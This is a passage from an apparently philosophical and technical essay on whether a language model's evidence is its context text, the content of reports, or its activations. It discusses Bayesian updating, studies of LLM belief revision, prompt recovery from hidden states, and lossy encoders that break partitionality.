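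The contents of different contexts can also be true together. In the three cups case, "The ball is not under cup 1" and "The ball is not under cup 2" can both be true, though only one of them can be the whole context. So if a model's evidence is the content of its context, the possible bodies of evidence do not form a partition, and they are factive only if every source is accurate. Reports fall between strings and contents. Total reports form a partition, because everything a text says, taken together, is one total report, but the string may not determine which report it expresses.

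An agent can learn from a report without taking its content as given. In an example from *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl 2025), your friend looks at a fair coin and says "Heads". You think it 60% likely that he is reporting accurately, 20% likely that he would say "Heads" regardless and 20% likely that he would say "Tails" regardless. Conditionalizing on the content would make you certain of heads, but conditionalizing on the fact that he said it gives heads a credence of 4/5. Given that he said "Heads", the probability is 3/5 that he is accurate and the coin shows heads, and 2/5 that he would have said it regardless, in which case heads and tails are equally likely.

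### A source that always names an empty box

Unreliable sources are one reason to distinguish reports from their contents. Another is that the two can differ as evidence even when every report is true and unambiguous, as in the Monty Hall puzzle.

A ball is in one of three boxes, and a model starts with credence 1/3 in each. A user asks whether the ball is in box 1. A search tool with access to the answer always returns a document that names an empty box other than box 1. If the ball is in box 1, the document is equally likely to name box 2 or box 3. The document reads "Box 3 is empty".

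The content rules out box 3 and nothing else, so conditionalizing on it gives boxes 1 and 2 a credence of 1/2 each. To conditionalize on having been told it, the model must also consider how likely the tool was to name box 3, depending on where the ball is. The tool was certain to name box 3 if the ball is in box 2, but had only an even chance of naming it if the ball is in box 1. This makes box 2 twice as likely as box 1, so the credence in box 1 stays at 1/3.

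If the tool instead ignored the question and picked one of the two empty boxes at random, possibly box 1, the same document would justify a different credence.

| Where the ball is | Tool avoids box 1: chance of naming box 3 | Credence after being told | Tool picks any empty box: chance of naming box 3 | Credence after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Box 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
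| Box 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The string and its content are the same in both versions, but the string got there in different ways. A model that assigns equal credence to each kind of tool should end up with a credence of 2/5 in box 1.

If the tool avoids box 1, conditionalizing on the content also has the defect Salow found in externalism. Whichever box the document names, the model's credence in box 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A user could make the model more confident in any box just by asking about it.

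### When the content is enough

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, work out when an agent can safely condition on the content alone. They call the set of possible facts about the subject (here, where the ball is) the naive space. The sophisticated space also specifies what the agent observes or is told. Conditioning in the sophisticated space is correct if its probabilities are, and the two methods agree about a report with content U under this condition:

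the chance of receiving the report is the same in every situation in U that has positive probability.

Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It holds in the second version of the example, where the tool names box 3 with probability 1/2 whether the ball is in box 1 or box 2, but not in the first, where the probabilities are 1/2 and 1.

No change to how the tool behaves when the ball is in box 1 would make the simpler method's answer of 1/2 correct for both documents. Let r be the chance that the tool names box 3 in that case. If the document names box 3 as empty, the model's credence in box 1 should be r / (1 + r), which equals 1/2 only if r = 1. But if r = 1, the tool names box 2 only when the ball is in box 3, so a document naming box 2 should reduce the credence in box 1 to 0. Grünwald and Halpern show more generally that if there are just two possible reports and each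 has some chance of occurring, the methods can agree on both reports only if the probability that the contents of both are true is 0 or 1.

They also prove that the methods agree for every probability distribution if and only if the contents of the possible reports never overlap. So an agent can ignore how it came to receive a report if the possible contents form a partition, but usually not if they overlap. In the terminology of evidence functions, if the content is the evidence, then conditionalizing on having been told it is auto-epistemic conditionalization, which gives different results from conditionalizing on the content itself, just as it did for Gallow's four situations.

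The larger space is harder to use because the agent needs to know how likely each source is to say each thing in each situation. Grünwald and Halpern point out that it may be unclear even what a source could have said. But they conclude that the naive space, though attractive, will generally give highly misleading answers. A language model would have to get the missing probabilities from training, which does at least expose it to a great deal of information about who writes what and when.

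### Do models conditionalize on the context?

In one sense, every language model conditionalizes on the text in its context window, and no experiment is needed to show it. The probability a model assigns to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the ones before. The probability of a continuation given the text so far is therefore the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one. This is conditionalization on a string, but it governs only the model's probabilities for further strings. It doesn't establish whether the model's credences about things such as museums and boxes respond properly to what it reads.

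Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested something closer to this. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. They measured the probability of each name before and after the remark, and in separate runs the probability of the remark after each name. By Bayes' theorem, the remark should change the log odds between the two authors by the log of the ratio of its own probabilities:

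log posterior odds − log prior odds = log [P(remark | Austen) / P(remark | Shakespeare)].

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides across 6,460 such comparisons. The remark comes before the name in some runs and after it in others, so the strings differ, and the arithmetic of next-token probabilities doesn't force the two sides to match. A high correlation suggests that the model treats the remark as information about the speaker in either order.

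The correlations ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But all the models updated too little. The slope of actual against expected updates was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models whose values Imran and colleagues list, so a remark that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by two or three. Imran and colleagues tested only models trained solely to predict text, and none larger than about 15 billion parameters.

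The coefficient also measures self-consistency, as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) observes, so a model could score well even if its likelihoods are badly wrong. Results can be much worse when beliefs are checked against an outside standard. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compares Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about an opponent's poker hand with a calculated posterior and finds almost no correlation (about 0.06) between the model's actual updates and the correct ones.

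Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o (both long superseded) to answer questions from three datasets, with and without a passage of text, and to state their confidence in their answers. Passages that supported the correct answer raised confidence, as they should. On science questions, GPT-4o's confidence rose from 0.925 to 0.986. A passage of false statements lowered it to 0.875, but a passage about a different science question lowered it even more, to 0.861. On arithmetic problems, false explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

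The last result may not be a failure to follow the evidence. The confidence scores are for whatever answer the model gives, and a model that accepts a false explanation may become more confident in a new, wrong answer. How to interpret the effect of irrelevant passages also depends on what counts as the evidence. If it is the content, a paragraph about volcanoes should not affect the answer to a question about cells. But if it is the string, the model's answer could reasonably depend on why someone might have supplied that paragraph. Passages from an entirely different field affected the models less. Still, irrelevant science passages reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 67% to 53%, so it was not using the text well on either view.

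Other tests check which statements a model accepts instead of measuring its credences. *AGM-Bench* uses the rules for adding new information to a set of beliefs from the AGM theory of belief revision (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson). As *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains them, Success requires an agent to accept the new information, and Inclusion forbids her to believe anything beyond her old beliefs, the new information and what follows from them. Across 2,400 artificial scenarios, seven models nearly always satisfied Success and kept their beliefs consistent. But they regularly violated Inclusion and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. After several revisions, they also kept information that the scenario had retracted.

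The models in *AGM-Bench* therefore tend to take the content of new text as given, as the theory requires. But the benchmark is a poor guide to whether they should, because Success assumes that the agent has learned p. An agent who has learned only that p is stated in a text, and who doubts the source, would violate Success for good reason.

### Do models distinguish a report from a fact?

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested this by presenting the same sentence both as "something else you learned" and as something that "someone said". Each sentence made a hypothesis about an everyday scene more or less likely, and the model gave a probability for the hypothesis before and after. In 15 configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of the 15, the "someone said" wording reduced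 this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

So most of the models respond to more than the content. We can't tell whether they discount hearsay by the right amount, because the data specify only which way each sentence should move the probability. The discount depends entirely on the wording, since both versions reach the model as text that somebody wrote, and "something else you learned" is only a claim.

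For simple cases, one can calculate how large the discount should be. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, used two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue, and a reporter who draws a chip and announces its colour. If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red, and the reporter tells the truth with probability q, the chance of hearing "red" when the urn is red is

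pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose p and q are both 0.8, and 80% of the chips in the blue urn are blue. The chance of hearing "red" is then 0.68 with the red urn and 0.32 with the blue one. Starting from even odds, an agent who sees a red chip should have credence 0.8 in the red urn, while one who only hears about it should have credence 0.68. If q were 1/2, hearing the report should leave the agent's credence at 0.5.

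Arnold and colleagues asked models to estimate a reporter's reliability without telling them what it was. With no description of the reporter, models from OpenAI and Anthropic treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions. The figure was 77% for a reporter described as a Black elementary-school boy and 17% for a white one, although the reported evidence was identical. The models often justified this as impartiality. In these sessions, the announced colour gave the model no reason to favour either urn, but the description of the reporter strongly affected what it did. A model can therefore set aside the content of a text while still responding to the string.

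### Weighing the text against what the model already favours

A Bayesian adds the force of new evidence to her prior log odds, and so gives those prior odds their full weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far models do the same. They recorded the probabilities a model gave to possible answers, then showed it a proposed answer as either a user's remark or a tool's output, and recorded the probabilities again. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, and described the results with the equation

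final log odds = k × prior log odds + effect of the proposed answer.

For a Bayesian, k is 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models tested. If a model initially favoured the right answer over a wrong one by 9 to 1 and k was 0.4, those odds would shrink to about 2.4 to 1 before the effect of the proposed answer itself. Models discounted their prior odds more when the proposal came from a tool than when it came from a user. They also gave more weight to the later of two messages, whereas order makes no difference for a Bayesian with independent sources.

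How a user described the source also affected the models' answers. Replacing "my calculator showed" with "I believe the answer is" made every model less likely to accept a wrong number, by a median of about 18 percentage points. This supports the view that the models' answers depend more on the whole string, including its account of where the information came from, than on the bare content.

Results from logic puzzles are the most awkward for any simple account. Each puzzle came with a proposed solution that broke at least one of the rules. Asked only to judge these proposals, most models rejected nearly all of them. Asked to solve the puzzles with the same proposals in the context, they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. For Qwen3-32B, both the rejection and adoption rates were 100%. Such a model has the information it needs to reject the proposal, but that information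 does not control its answer. It may be treating the proposal as something it is supposed to use rather than as evidence about the solution. The effect also varied with the amount of reasoning. On some scientific problems, Gemma-4-31B adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 21% when it reasoned at length.

### The model's own words

Another difficulty with calling the context the evidence is that the model writes some of it. Its earlier replies stay in the window and influence what it produces next, but they did not come from outside the model.

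These replies do not undermine the partition, since the context is still a single string. They also should not change an ideal agent's credences about the world. The software picks each token according to probabilities fixed by the earlier text, so the chance of picking it is the same in every situation that the earlier text leaves open. By the coarsening condition, an agent who knows this learns nothing about the outside world from the choice. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 that a coin is biased and happens to write "The coin is biased". Conditionalizing on having written those words leaves its credence at 0.7, while conditionalizing on their content would raise it to 1.

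Writing out intermediate steps can still be useful, because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token and the steps let it reach conclusions it would otherwise miss. In the formal picture, logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so this counts as better use of the evidence, not more evidence. If the model queries a search tool, the result is new evidence, although the query is not.

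Real models do not always ignore their own words in this way. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models the same coin flips either in one prompt or one at a time, with the model's replies left in the conversation. The smaller models sometimes made visibly different predictions in the two formats, though the gap was smaller in larger models. In a test with stories about social conflicts, models that replied to the user as the story unfolded favoured the user more than models that only read it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the replies, because the format of the conversation changed too.

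A model also can't always know that it wrote the words in its own turn, because developers can insert text there. Kawada and Kellis show that if the same transcript could have come from two different origins, no rule that looks only at the transcript can establish which one it came from. In such cases, evidence that a string occurred doesn't establish who wrote it, though a cryptographic tag could if something outside the transcript checked it.

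### Text that makes no difference

Text can also be in the window without affecting the model's credences. In a small test reported in *DeltaLogic*, the model Qwen3-1.7B kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where a changed premise should have changed it. The form of the text can matter too. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) finds that some smaller models' estimates follow a stated summary of coin tosses much more closely than the full record. Ignoring text is not always a mistake, and *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) counts it among the things a model has to do well. But if evidence is what credences respond to, text that has no effect on them is not evidence.

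Isaacs and Russell's test requires a network's credences to be sensitive to its evidence and insensitive to anything else. Partitioning situations by the string in the context window automatically meets the second condition. With the weights and settings fixed, the outside world can affect the network's probabilities only by changing the string, so two situations with the same string yield the same credences. But it fails the first condition if the network has the same credences in two contexts that differ by a paragraph.

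How often this happens depends on what we count as a difference. Almost any change to the text will alter some output probability at least slightly, but it may leave the model's credence about the museum or the ball practically unchanged. Whichever differences we count, the partition that the model's credences respond to is either the partition into strings or a coarser one.

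## Are the activations the evidence?

The text in the context window can affect a language model's answer only through the activations it produces. If two contexts produced the same activations, the model would give any given continuation the same probability after either one, however different the contexts looked to a reader. The activations are inside the model, as a perceptual state is inside a person, while the context window is more like a page the person is reading. Anyone who thinks that evidence consists of an agent's internal states therefore has a reason to treat the activations, rather than the text, as the model's evidence.

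One would expect activations to preserve fewer distinctions than the text contains, because some of a network's operations can turn different inputs into the same output. Attention blends information from many positions into one vector, and most networks also rescale each vector to a standard size, which discards its original length. If a whole network mapped two different contexts to the same state, evidence defined by that state would be compatible with both.

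### Why different prompts almost never collide

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealized model, two different prompts have zero probability of colliding, which means giving the same vector. The vector is the one that the final layer computes at the last position, and the model uses it to predict the next token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The proof holds the prompts fixed and treats the vector as a function of the network's weights.

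1. Each component of the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so does any combination of real-analytic functions by addition, multiplication, division by something other than zero, or feeding one into another. The final vector is therefore a real-analytic function of the weights.
2. For two different prompts, let h be the squared distance between their final vectors. Then h is also real-analytic, and it is zero exactly where the prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area.
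3. Some weights separate the two prompts, so h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the network can simply pass on the last token's own vector and position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can carry information from the first difference to the last position.
4. Developers draw the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, which gives any set of measure zero a probability of 0. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, and so finitely many pairs. The probability that any pair collides is therefore also 0.
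5. A step of gradient descent moves the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Outside a set of measure zero, this can stretch or bend a small region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a region without volume. After any fixed number of steps, the weights still have a continuous distribution, and collisions still have probability 0.

The theorem does not make collisions impossible. If someone deliberately gave two tokens the same initial vector, any two prompts that differed only by swapping those tokens would collide. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last-position vector in every layer. Its stated assumptions are that the weights and activations are exact real numbers, the set of prompts is finite, and training makes only smooth updates. Common practices such as clipping gradients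 and training in low precision violate these assumptions, so the theorem alone can't show whether the models people use are injective.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six language models by comparing the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last; the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits produced none either, though von Strauss found a few after rounding the activations to four bits.

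No search could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. For one small model, the single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs. But the search and the theorem support each other, and collisions are unlikely to be common in full precision.

### Recovering the prompt

If no two prompts share a state, the state identifies the prompt, and someone with enough computing power could recover the prompt from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm for this, SIPIT, which relies on the vector at each position depending only on the token there and the tokens before it.

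Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hidden prompt is *a b*. The algorithm runs the model on each of the three tokens and compares the results with the observed vector at position 1. Only *a* matches, so the algorithm then tries *a a*, *a b* and *a c* against the vector at position 2 and finds that *a b* matches. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V trials, and using the gradient of the mismatch usually finds the right token much sooner. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, the algorithm recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method does not depend on guessing what a person would write.

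The algorithm needs the model's weights and the vector at every position in some layer. By the theorem, the last vector alone is enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show how much successful recovery depends on the search. Their method adjusts an artificial token vector until the model's output matches the observed activations, then looks for the nearest real tokens. On ten-token prompts and the same small GPT-2 model, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and a longer search. Common function words caused most of the failures, because their vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered all of a shared set of 100 prompts and was 27 to 47 times faster.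 The activations held enough information to identify the prompt in every case, so the failures came from the search. Słowikowski and Majewski's method could also detect its mistakes, because a wrong token reproduced the observed activations far less accurately than a right one.

### The same partition as the text

The same-state construction can also take the activations as the state. If the network is injective, two situations have the same activations exactly when they have the same string in the context window. The activations and the string therefore divide the situations in the same way, so transparency holds for both or for neither.

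The activations therefore also have the string's main defect, because they fail Isaacs and Russell's test of perfect sensitivity whenever the string does. We could get a coarser partition from them only by choosing a part or feature that stays the same across some differences in the text.

In the contract example, the theorem implies that changing clause 14 almost certainly changes the activations in the idealized model. It does not settle whether the clause is part of the model's evidence.

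### Recoverable, usable and used

Whether information is available depends on who is trying to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In standard information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans even if the reader can't break the code and so can't use them, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them.

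Xu and colleagues make this precise by fixing a set 𝒱 of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The reader wants to predict Y from X. Let H(Y | X) be the lowest average prediction error that any method in 𝒱 can achieve with X, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, and let H(Y) be the lowest without X. The usable information is the improvement:

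usable information from X to Y = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible method, this is the ordinary measure, called mutual information. Otherwise it can be much smaller. Suppose X consists of the results of two fair coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, and Y is whether they differ. If 𝒱 contains every method, X provides one bit of information about Y, since the tosses determine Y. If 𝒱 contains only methods that take a weighted sum of the two numbers and convert it into a probability, X provides none, because no such method does better than answering 1/2 every time.

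But if an earlier step computes whether the tosses differ and adds the result to X, the limited reader also gets one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, though it can never create mutual information. A network's layers can reasonably be described as creating usable information, since each layer puts information from the text into a form that later layers can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can hold a lot of information about something but little that a given reader can use.

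Researchers often test what information a network's activations carry with a linear probe, which can only use weighted sums of the activations. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that judgements about what information is usable always assume something about the decoder. With a complicated enough decoder, one could say that the retina represents which object a person is looking at. For a language model's evidence, the natural decoder is the rest of the same network, meaning the later layers that process the activations and the later positions that can attend to them. The weights fix how this decoder works, and it isn't selected from a set as the best prediction method, so it may leave even usable information unused.

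In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make that distinction one of their principles for studying networks. They cite findings that models encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much the information matters to behaviour. They propose removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected.

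Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled*, found a large gap between what small networks' activations carry and what the networks use. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict sequences from a process with two hidden variables. They then trained the networks to make decisions whose correct answer depended on only one of the variables. To measure how much the networks used the irrelevant variable, they swapped histories that differed only in what they indicated about it. After the second training, information about that variable and the next token was 98% as recoverable from the activations as before, but the decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the variable. The same networks still used it to predict the next token.

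Li and colleagues put two histories in the same cell if the model makes each decision with the same probability after both. They call the resulting partition the model's *causal quotient*. It is the counterpart of the only partition that can pass Isaacs and Russell's test when the situation fixes the response. To find out which cell a history belongs to, one has to change the history and watch the decision, not just decode the activations.

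### What a model can compute from its own state

In computer science, Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, draw a related distinction between an agent's implicit and explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge is based on the agent's state, as in distributed systems. For explicit knowledge, the agent also has an algorithm that answers questions with "Yes", "No" or "?", and it explicitly knows a fact if its own algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about that fact.

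A processor whose register holds the product of two large primes knows the factors implicitly, but it knows them explicitly only if its algorithm can find them. According to *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, approaches that attribute knowledge to a machine based on the information in its state are accounts of implicit knowledge.

If a language model's activations are its local state, the theorem shows that the model implicitly knows the exact text in its context window, but not that it knows the text explicitly. SIPIT is an external algorithm that runs the model on one candidate prompt after another, whereas the model's own algorithm makes a single pass through its layers for each new token. A model that cannot quote clause 14 is therefore in the same position as a processor that cannot factor its number, even if SIPIT could recover every word.

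Explicit knowledge need not be transparent either. Halpern and Pucella prove in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that if an agent knows whatever its algorithm answers "Yes" to, no principles about knowledge are valid beyond those of propositional logic. Positive and negative access can therefore both fail. Even a *sound* algorithm, which never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No", may answer "Yes" when asked whether the museum closes in May and "?" when asked whether the agent knows this.

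But explicit knowledge is too strict a standard for the evidence a model updates on. A model's credence might respond correctly to a detail that the model could not report if asked. Such a detail still affects the credence, so whether the model uses a detail is a better standard than whether it can answer questions about it. The activations as a whole don't count as the evidence under either standard, because much of what SIPIT can recover from them meets neither.

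### How much evidence is behind an answer?

Even information that affects an answer may not affect it in the right way when more evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* tests this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who initially thinks every bias equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 1/2. If the next toss lands heads, the probability rises to 3/5 in the first case but only to about 0.51 in the second.

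The paper calls the current prediction the belief's *content*, and the number of new observations it is worth the belief's *weight*. Nobody can read the weight from the model's current answer, so the experimenters added new tosses and measured how far the answer moved. Let π be the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in m new tosses. Across many trials, they fitted the equation

new estimate = c + aπ + Sκ.

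The slope a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S measures how strongly the model responds to the new tosses. With m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is w = m × a/S. After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal observer has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64, the number of old tosses.

Nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, received the old evidence as either a *record* or a *summary*. The record lists every toss in order, while the summary gives only the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two as equivalent. The models then estimated either the number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability that the next toss would land heads. The table gives the weight of 64 observations for five of the models.

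| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 observations had the weight of 20 to 53 observations when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The errors also had no consistent direction. In Qwen3-32B, a summary had five times the weight of a record under one question and slightly less under the other.

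A more direct comparison uses cases in which a record and a summary initially led to estimates within two percentage points of each other. After the same sixteen new tosses, the estimates diverged in five of the six models that the experimenters ran on their own machines. In four of them, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the other. The models' estimates before the new tosses did not reveal that they would diverge.

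The discrepancy almost disappeared when models reasoned in writing before they answered. In the three models tested this way, 64 observations were worth 58 to 67 in either form. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and computed an answer from the total. They sometimes miscounted a long record, and the answer then followed the written number. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, the written counts and the true counts implied different estimates, and 179 of those answers followed the written counts, even though the record was still in the context and the activations still carried it.

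Some proprietary models did well without much visible reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave 64 observations a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users cannot switch off, gave them 66. GPT-6 Sol gave them 67 to 72 when presented as a record but only 39 to 49 as a summary. So a language model can respond to the amount of evidence, though outsiders cannot tell whether these models keep track of it internally or work it out before each answer.

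### Why new evidence undid a steered answer

The same experiments tested whether an answer can exist in the activations without any text to support it. They used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. The vector was the average difference between the activations for records with 75% heads and those for records with 25%. The experimenters added it once, at the last few positions of a record of sixteen tosses. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, this changed the predicted chance of heads by about as much as a real change in the record would have, and sometimes by more.

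Sixteen new tosses removed most of the steering effect. At most 12% of it remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, while more than 40% of the effect of a real difference between records remained in both. The new evidence caused the drop, since the steered answer persisted when a passage about a library, of the same length, replaced the tosses.

*Same Answer, Different Future* explains this by proposing that the models keep no running count of their evidence, but attend to the earlier tosses again and re-estimate the answer for each prediction. On this account, a real record still pulls the estimate towards its own share of heads after new tosses arrive. Steering changes the answer without adding any tosses to the text, so the model's next estimate draws only on the original record and the new tosses.

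Two further tests support this account. In Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenters blocked positions after a 64-toss record from attending to its first 48 tosses. The record's effect on the prediction fell to 34% of its former size, and its weight to 29%. But the model had attended to the first 48 tosses when it computed its activations for the last sixteen. By the injectivity theorem, those activations almost certainly still identified the entire record, so SIPIT-style recovery was possible in principle, but the model could not make up for the blocked tosses. In the other test, copying the activations from the end of a long record into a short one did not give the short record the long one's weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record counted for about 2 observations both before and after the copying, compared with 21 for a real record of 64.

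The account may not apply to every design. In Qwen3.8-27B, steering at sixteen positions kept 40% of its effect after sixteen new tosses, while a real difference between records kept 29%. Three quarters of that model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier positions, which could explain why it keeps an answer that no text supports. But only one such model was tested, so the difference might have some other cause. The tests also cover only estimates of a coin's bias and do not identify which part of the network does the rereading.

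If the account is right, the place to look for a model's evidence is the activations at many earlier positions, not a single vector that sums up what the model has learned so far. The last vector may identify the whole text, but the model draws on those earlier activations for its next answer. They stand in for the text, and which of them matter depends on the question.

The partition can even depend on how we ask for the same probability. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of tosses, its predictions followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but a stated probability of heads with a slope of only 0.01. When it answered the question about the next hundred tosses, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated probability. So two contexts that state different probabilities fall into practically the same cell if we judge by the model's continuations, but into different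 cells if we judge by its estimates. The two kinds of output agree more closely in some larger models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, whose estimates follow the record with a slope of 0.97. For the smaller model, we could combine the two partitions and call the result its evidence, but each kind of output would then not depend on some of that evidence. It is more accurate to say that the same activations supply different evidence to different outputs.

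## When does lossy encoding break partitionality?

In exact arithmetic, a network's activations almost certainly identify its whole context. Real systems lose information when they round numbers, delete parts of their memory and replace old conversations with summaries. A system can lose a great deal this way and still have evidence that forms a partition, depending on how the loss happens. Losing part of a text therefore isn't in itself a failure of transparency, even though the system can no longer determine exactly which text it received.

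### Four contexts on a ring

Suppose a network receives one of four equally likely contexts, numbered 1 to 4 and arranged in a ring, so that 1 comes after 4. Identifying the context takes 2 bits of information. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with even odds.

Suppose the encoder maps contexts 1 and 2 to the same state and gives contexts 3 and 4 their own states. Half the time the state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and otherwise it leaves none, so the encoder preserves 1.5 of the 2 bits on average. The sets of contexts compatible with each state are {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. These sets are disjoint, so transparency holds, at least in the sense in which an observer ascribes knowledge to a processor based on its state.

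Every deterministic encoder partitions its inputs, and so does any chain of them, because later steps can merge cells but can't make them overlap.

Suppose instead that the encoder maps each context to its own state or the next context's state, with probability 1/2 each. Context 1 produces state 1 or state 2, and context 4 produces state 4 or state 1. State 2 could therefore have come from context 1 or 2, and state 3 from context 2 or 3. These sets of possible contexts overlap, so they don't form a partition. Each state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the context, so the encoder preserves 1 bit.

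| Encoder | Contexts the states leave open | Bits preserved | Partition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges 1 with 2 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 1.5 | Yes |
| Merges 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 | Yes |
| Own state or the next, 50% each | {4, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} | 1 | No |
| Own state 90%, the next 10% | {4, 1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} | 1.53 | No |

The amount of information an encoder loses does not determine whether it breaks partitionality. The second and third encoders preserve the same amount, and the fourth preserves more than either of the first two.

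Noise does not always cause overlap either. If each context produced one of two states at random, but no two contexts had a state in common, the state would still identify the context. For each state, take the set of contexts that can produce it. These sets form a partition exactly when contexts that share one possible state share all of them. Suppose contexts i and j can both produce state s, and i can also produce t. Then i belongs to both the set for s and the set for t. In a partition those sets must be identical, so j can produce t as well. Conversely, if contexts that share one state share all of them, any two sets with a member in common are the same set. The noisy ring fails this condition because contexts 1 and 2 can both produce state 2, but context 1 can also produce state 1 and context 2 cannot.

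Noise can also affect only one of two cases. In an example from Isaacs and Russell, a woman waiting for an old friend always recognizes her friend, but half the time she mistakes a similar-looking stranger for her friend. A guess of "stranger" is therefore always right, but after a guess of "friend" both possibilities remain open. If the two were equally likely beforehand, her best plan is to be certain it is a stranger after guessing "stranger" and to have credence 2/3 in "friend" after guessing "friend". She cannot reach 2/3 by conditionalizing on any set of these two possibilities. The fourth encoder in the table has the same effect. After state 2, the best credences are 0.9 in context 2 and 0.1 in context 1, although both started at 1/4.

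### Evidence finer than the network can track

The deterministic encoder that merges contexts 1 and 2 can still seem to break transparency if we take the network's evidence to be the exact text. Its evidence in context 1 is then {1}, but the network is in the same state in both contexts and can't distinguish them. It therefore seems to have evidence that it can't identify.

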